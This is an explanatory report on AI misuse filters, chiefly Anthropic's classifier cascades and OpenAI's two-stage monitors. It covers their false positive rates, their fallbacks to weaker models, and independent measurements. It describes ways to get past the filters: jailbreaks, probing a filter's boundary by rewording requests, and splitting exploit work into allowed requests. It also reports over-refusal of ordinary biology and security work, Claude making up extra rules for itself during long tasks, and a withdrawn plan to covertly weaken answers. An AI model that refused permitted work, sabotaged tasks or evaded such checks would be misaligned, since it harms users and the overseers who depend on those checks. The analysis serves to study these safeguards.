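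If the probe gives a chemist's question a logit of 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives it −4 (2%), the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would allow the question. If the classifier's logit were −2 instead, the final logit would be 0.2, or 55%, and the system would refuse. At that threshold, a question the probe flags passes only if the classifier's logit is at least about 1.2 times as far below zero as the probe's is above it, so some of the probe's extra flags on science questions may remain after the second stage.

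### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four systems on compute, resistance to attack and refusals. They offered people rewards to attack each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative compute for screening | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
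|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system (probe, then probe and classifier) | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is the clearest result, and the cascade formula predicts its last step well. With a first stage that uses almost no compute and an escalation rate of 5.5%, the average compute is 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. This matches the table.

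The vulnerability rates are based on very small counts, as the attackers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 high-risk vulnerabilities in the four systems. If the final system had been as weak as the previous generation, they would have found about 3.7 on average in their 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the test questions partway through the series. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

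The 0.073% refusal rate for the last generation and the 0.38% in the paper by Sharma and colleagues, who invented that design, come from different classifiers. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals from a research system for chemical weapons, measured on 5,000 sampled conversations. Its developers had looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer WildChat conversations, with a limit of 5% on single questions. The 0.073% comes from a later version that covers all four kinds of weapon, with a smaller output classifier and a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Anthropic measured this rate on real traffic in the first week after deployment. The stricter limit on refusals probably explains much of the gap, though nobody has published a test that separates its effect from that of the other differences.

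The size of the redesign's improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is 32% from a baseline of 0.073%, and refusals increased compared with the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

Most of the drop in false positives seems to have come before the probe. In September 2025 Anthropic said that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers and by half since May. It gave no rates, but a tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, which matches the exchange classifier's rate in the table and is about half of 0.073%. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed for screening. Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Part of that difference may come from the guarded model, since the same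 filter adds a smaller percentage to the compute of a larger model.

### A month of shadow deployment

The final system's 0.05% comes from the shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, these rates would produce the following daily numbers.

| | Share of traffic | Exchanges a day |
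|---|---|---|
| Escalated by the probe | 5.5% | 550,000 |
| Flagged by the final system | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Flagged at the 2025 research system's rate | 0.38% | 38,000 |

The second stage would release about 545,000 of the 550,000 escalated exchanges. If the system instead blocked every exchange the probe flagged, it would interrupt one in 18.

Reading all 5,000 flags at three minutes each would take 250 hours a day, but an operator can estimate precision from a sample. Reviewers could label 400 randomly chosen flags in 20 hours and know the share of correct ones to within about five percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues don't report such a check for December, so the share of flags that were mistakes is unknown. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, the same mistake that *Exstill* made.

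A shadow deployment also can't show how people react to being blocked. A student whose question is blocked may rephrase it two or three times and set off the filter each time, which would raise the flag rate once blocking is turned on. An attacker might do the same, or give up. With an ordinary classifier, developers could measure this by turning on blocking for a small share of users, but here that would leave the other users either unprotected or behind the old filter.

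From September 2025, when a filter interrupted a conversation with Sonnet 4.5, the user could continue it with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky. This early form of fallback made false positives less disruptive. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers who use the API that the filters may occasionally block legitimate requests.

### Who measured it, and on what

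Cunningham and colleagues thank government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the filters to test how hard they are to break. The figures for refusals and compute come only from Anthropic, since no one else can see the traffic. An independent researcher could send harmless chemistry questions to the model and count the refusals, but that wouldn't show the refusal rate across everything customers ask.

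All the figures also concern a single subject area that few customers ask about. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible and noted that some other companies had built similar classifiers for biological weapons. This is good evidence that a narrow filter is practical for a company to run, but weaker evidence that a wide one would be.

Anthropic could probably cover more subjects without much more compute, because several probes could read the same activations. But each subject would need its own constitution, experts and test attacks, and Anthropic would have to retrain every probe for each new model and whenever changes in traffic made it less accurate. False positives would also add up across the filters. Most would probably come from subjects that many people use for ordinary work, such as most of biology, which Anthropic later added to its filter for Claude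 Fable 5.

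## Claude Fable 5 and its broad cyber and biology filters

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that covered most of biology and chemistry, a wide range of cybersecurity work, and attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic's apps notified the user of the switch.

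Fable 5 belongs to a class of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April Anthropic gave the first of these models only to selected organisations that defend important software. In June it gave those organisations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber filters, and released Fable 5 to everyone else.

### Why Anthropic covered so much

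Anthropic had designed its narrow 2025 filter mainly to stop amateurs. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it no longer relied on that filter alone because it worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research and because its models had become much more useful for real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a kind of virus that carries gene therapies into cells. It did better than models specialised in proteins, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. Gene therapy companies need such predictions, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need them too.

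An expert who wants help with one step of a weapons project can make the request look like ordinary research. Anthropic mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Nobody could tell from a single question about how the venom works what the person asking plans to do with the answer. Cybersecurity has the same problem, because a company looking for security holes in its own website asks much the same questions as an attacker.

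Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by making the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cyber filter is meant to block ambiguous requests as well as harmful ones, and the margin blocks additional requests beyond those. Suppose most requests that score above 0.6 are ambiguous or harmful, but a few harmful ones score only 0.4 because the classifier makes mistakes. A threshold of 0.3 would block those too, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

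The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, many of which move a request only slightly past the filter's boundary. If that boundary is far from the dangerous material, these jailbreaks get the attacker only a harmless answer.

Anthropic chose to release Fable with a crude filter and refine the filter afterwards. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

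### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

At launch Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session usually contains many requests, so the rate per request is lower. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance $q$ of setting off a filter, then 5% of sessions would correspond to

$$1-(1-q)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.26\%$$

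The true rate would then be under 0.26% of requests. That upper limit is about five times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's narrow weapons filter flagged in December 2025.

The session length is an assumption, and flags probably cluster in a few sessions, as the pharmacology student's would. If five of the 20 requests in each affected session were flagged, the ceiling would be 1.25% of requests.

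The weaker model can also keep answering after a flag. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), describes an automatic fallback that sends later turns of the same conversation straight to Opus. If the first flag is equally likely at any point in a 20-request session, Opus answers 10.5 of the 20 requests on average. Opus then answers at most about 2.6% of all requests, ten times the maximum share that would be flagged if flags were independent.

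Like the other flag rates, the 5% includes some correctly flagged requests. It is also an average over all of Fable's users, most of whom presumably weren't asking about biology.

### What fallback leaves to developers

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to Opus is automatic. A company that builds on Anthropic's programming interface (API) gets a refusal by default, with a label for the filter that fired. Its programmers have to request the fallback to Opus in every request, since no setting covers the whole account. Bricken and colleagues warn that a "retry" button or a helper agent often builds its own request and can leave the fallback out. Resending the same request to Fable doesn't help, because the refused text is still in the conversation and sets off the filter again.

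At launch, automatic fallback worked on Anthropic's own API and its platform on Amazon's cloud. Customers who reached Fable through Amazon Bedrock, Google or Microsoft had to add the fallback to their own software. Anthropic bore part of the expense. It didn't charge for the input when a filter blocked a request before any answer appeared. It also charged only 10% of the normal input price for Opus to reread the conversation, instead of the 125% or 200% that switching models would usually cost.

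So a false positive that only gives a chat user a slightly worse answer can break a developer's product, at least until someone finds the request that lacks a fallback.

### What outsiders found

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and Opus answered instead, as he recounts in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time his article appeared, Fable was answering the question normally.

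An unsigned report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured false positives more systematically. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the exam set that Sharma and colleagues also used, and gave them to Fable 5 one at a time through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
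| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable's filters, not the wording of the test.

The report's main result is a false positive rate of 36% (43 of 120 questions). That rate depends on the choice of subjects, half of which were in biology, chemistry or medicine. Testing high-school biology and seven subjects like philosophy would have given 12.5%. The report also emphasises that Fable blocked school biology more often than virology. With 15 questions in each, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the filter were equally likely to block questions in both subjects. Fable blocked no computer security questions, possibly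 only because the cyber filter looks for practical hacking tasks, which exam questions don't contain.

The school biology result is harder to attribute to chance, because the filter would be very unlikely to block all 15 questions if it blocked fewer than about 78% of such questions overall. But Anthropic roughly intended this result, since it launched Fable with almost all biology blocked. The tester also measured the filter at only one moment, and the report warns that Anthropic can retune it at any time.

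*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from professional testers. One of them, Vals AI, tested Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second best of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. It fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

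The score fell by about 38 points because the filter blocked questions, not because Fable became worse at science. If both scores come from the same run, those points come from blocked questions that Opus then got right. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 38% of the questions, and at most 44%, because Fable answered nearly 56% correctly on its own. A developer who hadn't set up the fallback would have received no answers to the blocked questions. A user of Anthropic's apps would have received Opus's answers, and lost only the difference between those and Fable's. Across Vals AI's whole index, where few questions were about biology or hacking, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

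Other testers found rates in between. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. They also reported pass rates of 22.8% on tasks that Fable did alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over, and 22.0% overall. These pass rates imply that Opus took over on about 15% of the tasks, so the 35% figure probably measures something else.

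Exam questions and benchmark tasks contain far more science than ordinary traffic does. These tests are good evidence of what a biologist or chemist would have experienced in June, and they are compatible with the filters triggering at a rate below 5% across all users.

### The hidden limits on AI research

The launch announcement listed the three areas described so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, describes classifiers for a fourth area, requests about frontier language models, such as how to build the infrastructure that trains them. Anthropic added these classifiers because it worried that other companies would use Fable to build equally powerful models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

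At first, Anthropic planned to have Fable give a worse answer when these classifiers fired, without telling the user. It named three ways to weaken the answer: changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the original passage's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, which would lower that share, but the limits would still have affected a few organisations heavily.

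Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

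On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests do. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible filter takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden filter more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

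An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows that his wording failed. He can change a few words and try again until the notice disappears, and after enough attempts he knows roughly where the filter's boundary is. To keep him out, Anthropic has to widen the filter further beyond the requests it wants to block, which catches more harmless ones. A weakened answer is harder to learn from, because he can't easily distinguish it from a mediocre one.

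But a harmless user can't tell them apart either. She has no reason to report a mistake she doesn't know about, so Anthropic would lose one way of finding false positives. Justice Stevens made the same objection to library filters. People whose requests were never filtered may also start to suspect the filter whenever an answer disappoints them.

That suspicion lasted into November, when users with long machine learning projects were still accusing Claude of sabotage, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had withdrawn the hidden limits on 10 June and had never trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed some of the complaints on excessive caution, saying that during a long task Claude sometimes makes up extra rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful.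 His explanation may well be true, but users who know that Anthropic once planned to weaken answers secretly have less reason to believe it.

It is unclear how much broader the visible filter had to be. An Anthropic spokesperson warned of more false positives, but when the company revised the system card on 11 June, it removed the 0.03% estimate from the passage without replacing it.

### A government order and a stricter classifier

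In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, but it didn't say how many there were. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

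Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic believed the researchers had got into the safety margin but no further. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

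Judging by Anthropic's own evidence, the new classifier did little to hinder attackers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do what Fable had done. The extra false positives may still have been worth accepting, because they helped end an outage that had left every user without the model. Unlike the decision about the original margin, though, the decision to widen the filter was a response to a government's reaction to a breach. A wide margin makes such breaches more likely, because the filter is then supposed to block many harmless answers, and any that get through count as breaches.

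Anthropic then proposed a scale to help companies and governments judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

Along with the scale, Anthropic published its rules for what the cyber filter should cover. IT Brief New Zealand describes four groups of activity, each with a different response: prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual uses" that could serve either attack or defence, and benign uses. Anthropic invited criticism of where it had drawn the lines. Libraries could not have given N2H2 this kind of criticism because its list was secret.

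### Narrowing the biology filter

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one trained on a rewritten constitution. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Users could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors and nurses could use it for more of their clinical work.

The change came eight and a half weeks after the launch, and Fable was unavailable for more than two of those weeks. This fits Anthropic's estimate that a better filter would have taken weeks or months.

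Very few people ask for help with biological weapons, so nearly all of the fallbacks that disappeared must have been false positives. The drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether a few dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic said only that the new classifier would still "generally" flag such requests, and it published no recall figure.

Fable's filters still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which the newer Opus 5 answered instead. The pharmacology student could ask Fable to explain a blood test, but her question about nerve agents might still go to Opus. Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the people with the most to gain from a stronger model in biology still couldn't use it for that work.

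### Letting defenders look for bugs

When Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, its cyber filter began to let users ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The filter continued to block the same request for compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that a software company ships to its customers. A company normally has the source code of its own products, while an attacker often has only the binary. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary for vulnerabilities, but the filter blocks their requests too.

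This is a clever place to draw the line, because the classifier can check the file type and doesn't have to infer the user's intentions. It works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

Anthropic expected the new filter on Fable 5.1 to produce far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than on Opus 5. It attributed the difference from Opus 5 to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. To test the improvement, it took cyber-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many the new filter would block. The sample is realistic, but the count depends on how well the language model identified defensive sessions.

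Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score in Anthropic's test of harmful requests. A test with that result can't reveal a small loss of protection, so attempts by outsiders are more useful. The firm Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to get exploits for known vulnerabilities, and it never got a complete working one from Fable alone. It reported 11 partial successes. In ten of them, the testers had divided the task into requests that the rules allow, such as a fix for the flaw and a test of whether the fix works, so every use that Anthropic adds to the allowed list gives attackers another kind of request to combine in this way.

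The filters narrowed again in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If these were the only two kinds of block, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. If Anthropic measured every reduction in the same way and Fable 5.1 used the August filter, 100 biology fallbacks in June would have become 15 in August and about 9 in November. Anthropic described the new safeguards as being as robust as the previous ones. They still blocked penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and most biology research.

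### Keeping everyone's traffic for 30 days

The monitoring also takes away some of Fable users' privacy. Anthropic stores all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through another company's cloud. If a service handled 10 million exchanges a day, Anthropic would hold 300 million of them at any time.

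Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping this data. A monitor can detect an attack split into many innocent-looking requests, as Trajectory Labs did, only if it can put those requests back together. Someone also has to be able to read the exchange to find out whether a flag was a mistake. Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

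Some customers can't accept this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. A law firm that has promised its clients not to let outsiders store their documents would also have to do without Fable. The monitor limits these customers' use of Fable even if it would never flag anything they write. Hackers could also steal the stored exchanges.

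### Access for people who prove who they are

Anthropic offers verified access to specialists whom the filters block. At launch, this consisted of little more than access to Mythos 5 for organisations that already had its predecessor, and a plan to admit a small number of biologists. By September, Anthropic had a Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxed the biology filters on Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations. The Cyber Verification Program still covered only Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access.

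According to Anthropic's support pages, the cyber programme added Mythos 5.1 and moved to three levels of access on 6 October. The programme is open only to paying customers. Companies on the Enterprise plan can also use Mythos without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests fixes. Anthropic can allow this because the product does one defensive job, whereas a person with direct access to Mythos can ask for anything.

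### Blocked defenders and undeterred attackers

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he works on. It found one that could be fixed by changing a single line, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He could have applied for verification, but he objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, all with no guarantee of approval. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the repair.

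His November post is one angry account, and he doesn't say which Claude model blocked him. Anthropic lists repairing a known flaw as a benign use, so if the model was Fable, blocking that request was a mistake by Anthropic's own rules. He also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his own services, which is closer to what the filter is supposed to stop, though a responsible engineer has good reason to ask.

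He also argues that the filters don't stop criminals, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. He is probably right about the job he describes. If GLM 5.3 could prove that the flaw existed, it could have done so for an attacker. The argument is weaker for work that only the strongest models can do. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. A criminal limited to an open model would presumably find fewer. So his objection counts mostly against the safety margin, where Fable withholds help that is easy to get elsewhere.

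Anthropic defends the broad filters by arguing that the alternative in June was no general release. If it had held Fable back, the engineer would have had only Opus 4.8, whereas with the filters he could use Fable and fall back on Opus for whatever they blocked. Compared with having no release, a false positive interrupts his work, or makes the request fail if his software lacks the fallback, but it doesn't take away anything he had before.

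The defence was strongest in June. It relies on Anthropic's own estimate of how soon a narrower filter could have been ready, which nobody outside the company can check. It justifies a delay of weeks or months, but Fable had been on sale for more than five months when the engineer wrote his post.

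## OpenAI's two-stage monitors and verified-user access

OpenAI also screens requests about biology and cybersecurity, but it uses a language model with written rules to make the difficult judgements. It counts flags against each user's account, so a few mistaken flags can lock someone out of its best models for days.

### Two stages for biology

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. The company's Preparedness Framework, a rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards for any model that reaches the level "High", which in biology means that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI says in the agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But its models had been approaching the threshold, so it turned the safeguards on as a precaution, as Anthropic had done with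 Opus 4 two months earlier.

The monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast topic classifier first decides whether the text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. This model assigns the text to a category in a written taxonomy. "Biological weaponization" covers requests with almost no legitimate use, such as how to evade screening of synthetic DNA orders. "High risk dual use" covers any real help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent such as a virus. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations. The monitor blocks the first two categories and allows the third.

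A student who asks how a weakened virus trains the immune system would get an answer, but a vaccine researcher who asks how to grow that virus probably wouldn't, because OpenAI acknowledges that its high-risk category includes work on vaccines. The researcher's question is a benign trigger, like the accounting department's bills. It is harmless but belongs to the category the classifier is meant to detect, so a more accurate classifier would still block it.

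OpenAI also looks for accounts that seem to be working towards a biological threat. Automated systems flag the accounts, experts review them, and the company can ban the user or, in extreme cases, notify the police. Before the launch, OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from people it had hired to attack the system. Every attacker active on those days was placed in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, but the attackers spent hours trying to break the system, which may have made them easier to detect. The test also included no legitimate virologists, so it did not measure how often the process would wrongly flag them.

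### How much the two stages catch

OpenAI published the recall and precision of each stage.

| Stage | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Texts resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Hard cases labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The synthetic labels presumably came from another model, so the 96% measures agreement with that model. The hard cases included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and texts on the border between high and low risk.

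The topic classifier's mistakes mostly waste compute. If 5% of a million exchanges were about biology, the classifier would escalate 48,000 of those 50,000, along with about 17,000 on other subjects. The reasoning model would then read 6.5% of all traffic and could clear the 17,000 before any user noticed.

For the whole monitor to catch a harmful text, both stages have to flag it. Multiplying the two recalls gives

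$$0.960 \times 0.838 \approx 0.80$$

so about one harmful text in five would get through. The multiplication assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes, but this turns out not to matter much. If both recalls applied to the same harmful texts, the monitor would catch at least 79.8% of them, when the two stages never miss the same text, and at most 83.8%, when the second stage misses everything that the first one does.

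A more serious problem is that the recalls come from different tests. The 96% is for biology in general, most of it harmless. A plain request for help with a virus is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average text, while one disguised as a recipe is harder. The 83.8% comes from cases OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so the reasoning model should catch a larger share of plain requests. For an amateur who simply asks, 80% is therefore probably too low an estimate.

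It may be much too high for an expert attacker. The monitor checks an exchange several times, and a weapons project would need many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 20% chance of evading the monitor, five in a row would all evade it only about once in 3,000 attempts. But a universal jailbreak would probably work on all five, so the chances are far from independent. During development, Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI then patched them all.

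In August 2025 OpenAI applied the same monitor to the reasoning versions of GPT-5 without testing it again. Unlike Anthropic's linear probe, the monitor reads text, so it doesn't need retraining for a new model, but its accuracy could still change with different users and answers. Testers on a platform called Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to jailbreak GPT-5, and 277 succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't really harmful. However, the examples came from only six kinds of jailbreak, and the AI Security Institute found another that evaded every layer.

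None of this shows how often the monitor blocks a biologist by mistake. The 64.7% precision comes from a test set of hard cases, and OpenAI's system cards for the agent and GPT-5 give no flag rate for real traffic. The company does expect its rules to block too much rather than too little.

### Adding cybersecurity

The agent's hacking abilities were below High, so its monitor covered only biology. OpenAI added monitoring for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding tool Codex. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI decided that it could no longer rule out that the model's hacking abilities were High. A month later, OpenAI applied the cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

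| Release | Level | What OpenAI screened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | The agent's traffic, for biology |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | High in biology | Traffic to the reasoning versions, in ChatGPT and the API, for biology |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Coding traffic, for cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Traffic in ChatGPT and the API, for cybersecurity |

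Each extension followed from OpenAI's judgement of what the model could do, which it can make before anyone has misused the model. That judgement identifies the subject of concern but doesn't measure how many people work in it harmlessly. Few customers grow viruses, while programmers deal with security all the time.

OpenAI therefore made the cyber rules more permissive than the biology rules. Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced security skills by default, subject to monitoring. People who used the riskier skills often had to prove their identity to keep access to them. When the monitor flagged a request, OpenAI could send it to a less capable model or count the flag as a strike against the account, and enough strikes could lead to a warning, restricted access or a ban.

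This monitor was noticeably less precise than the one for biology. Its topic classifier had a recall of over 90%. On hard cases, its reasoning model caught 77.8% of the harmful prompts, with a precision of 37.1%. It caught 88.8% of the harmful answers, but with a precision of 24.1%, so about three in four flags on answers were wrong. Multiplying the recalls of the two stages as before gives a combined recall of about 70% for prompts and 80% for answers, with the same reservations. If a tenth of the answers in the test were harmful, the monitor would have flagged about 31% of the harmless ones.

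OpenAI lists this low precision among the remaining risks of the release, because reviewers sorting through so many false positives will take longer to reach a real attacker. In 2,151 hours, testers also confirmed 132 cases that the reasoning model should have blocked but missed, and a separate 1,375-hour effort produced six universal jailbreaks. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that the monitor was only one of several safeguards and that it could fix the gaps later.

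Restricting users only after repeated flags reduces the effect of isolated mistakes, but it can still lock out people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Suppose that five flags in a week lead to a restriction, and that a web developer and a security engineer each send 1,000 requests a week. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the developer would average one false flag every ten weeks and almost never reach five in a week. With a rate of 1%, the engineer would average ten a week and probably lose access within days.

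### Coders sent to an older model

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without full API access so that nobody could automate the model at scale. Paying customers could use the model through Codex, but when the monitor classified their traffic as too risky, the older GPT-5.2 answered instead. OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety* warned that this would occasionally happen to people doing work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

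On 12 February a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, according to a post on the forum Hacker News, *Ask HN* (2026). The user switched on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The same thing happened again after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. Another user complained in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company was taking the model away from people with "false triggers about cybersecurity". A bug reportedly caused some of these flags, and OpenAI fixed it.

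OpenAI hadn't yet added a notice to most versions of Codex, so users had to check the logs or guess. *Cyber Safety* gives no count of the affected accounts. The complaints are good evidence that the mistakes happened, but not of how common they were.

The rerouting also applied to accounts rather than single requests, so a user who had set off the monitor could lose the better model for harmless work as well. OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still described limits on whole accounts in the API, which lasted seven days unless support staff restored access sooner. A company that serves many people through one account can give each person an identifier, so that OpenAI can cut off only that person. Without identifiers, one customer of a coding service could get all the others cut off too.

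*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an unofficial guide, advised people to report false flags, check which model was answering and reword anything that sounded like security work. An attacker would also try rewording, so honest users had a reason to practise getting around the monitor.

The complaints continued into the summer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes reports from security professionals, engineers who keep servers running and even game designers that Codex had interrupted their sessions or flagged their accounts.

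### Changing the rules without retraining

OpenAI describes the second stage of its cyber monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model it published for other developers. Each time it runs, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy as text along with the content to judge, rather than learning what to flag from labelled examples. It reasons about how the policy applies before giving its verdict, so a reviewer can read an explanation with each flag.

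Suppose a policy forbids help with exploiting software flaws, and programmers complain that the classifier also blocks repairs. The operator can add a sentence to the policy allowing fixes for known flaws, and the new rule applies from the next request. With an ordinary classifier, staff would have to relabel the old examples of repairs, write or generate new ones, and retrain the classifier.

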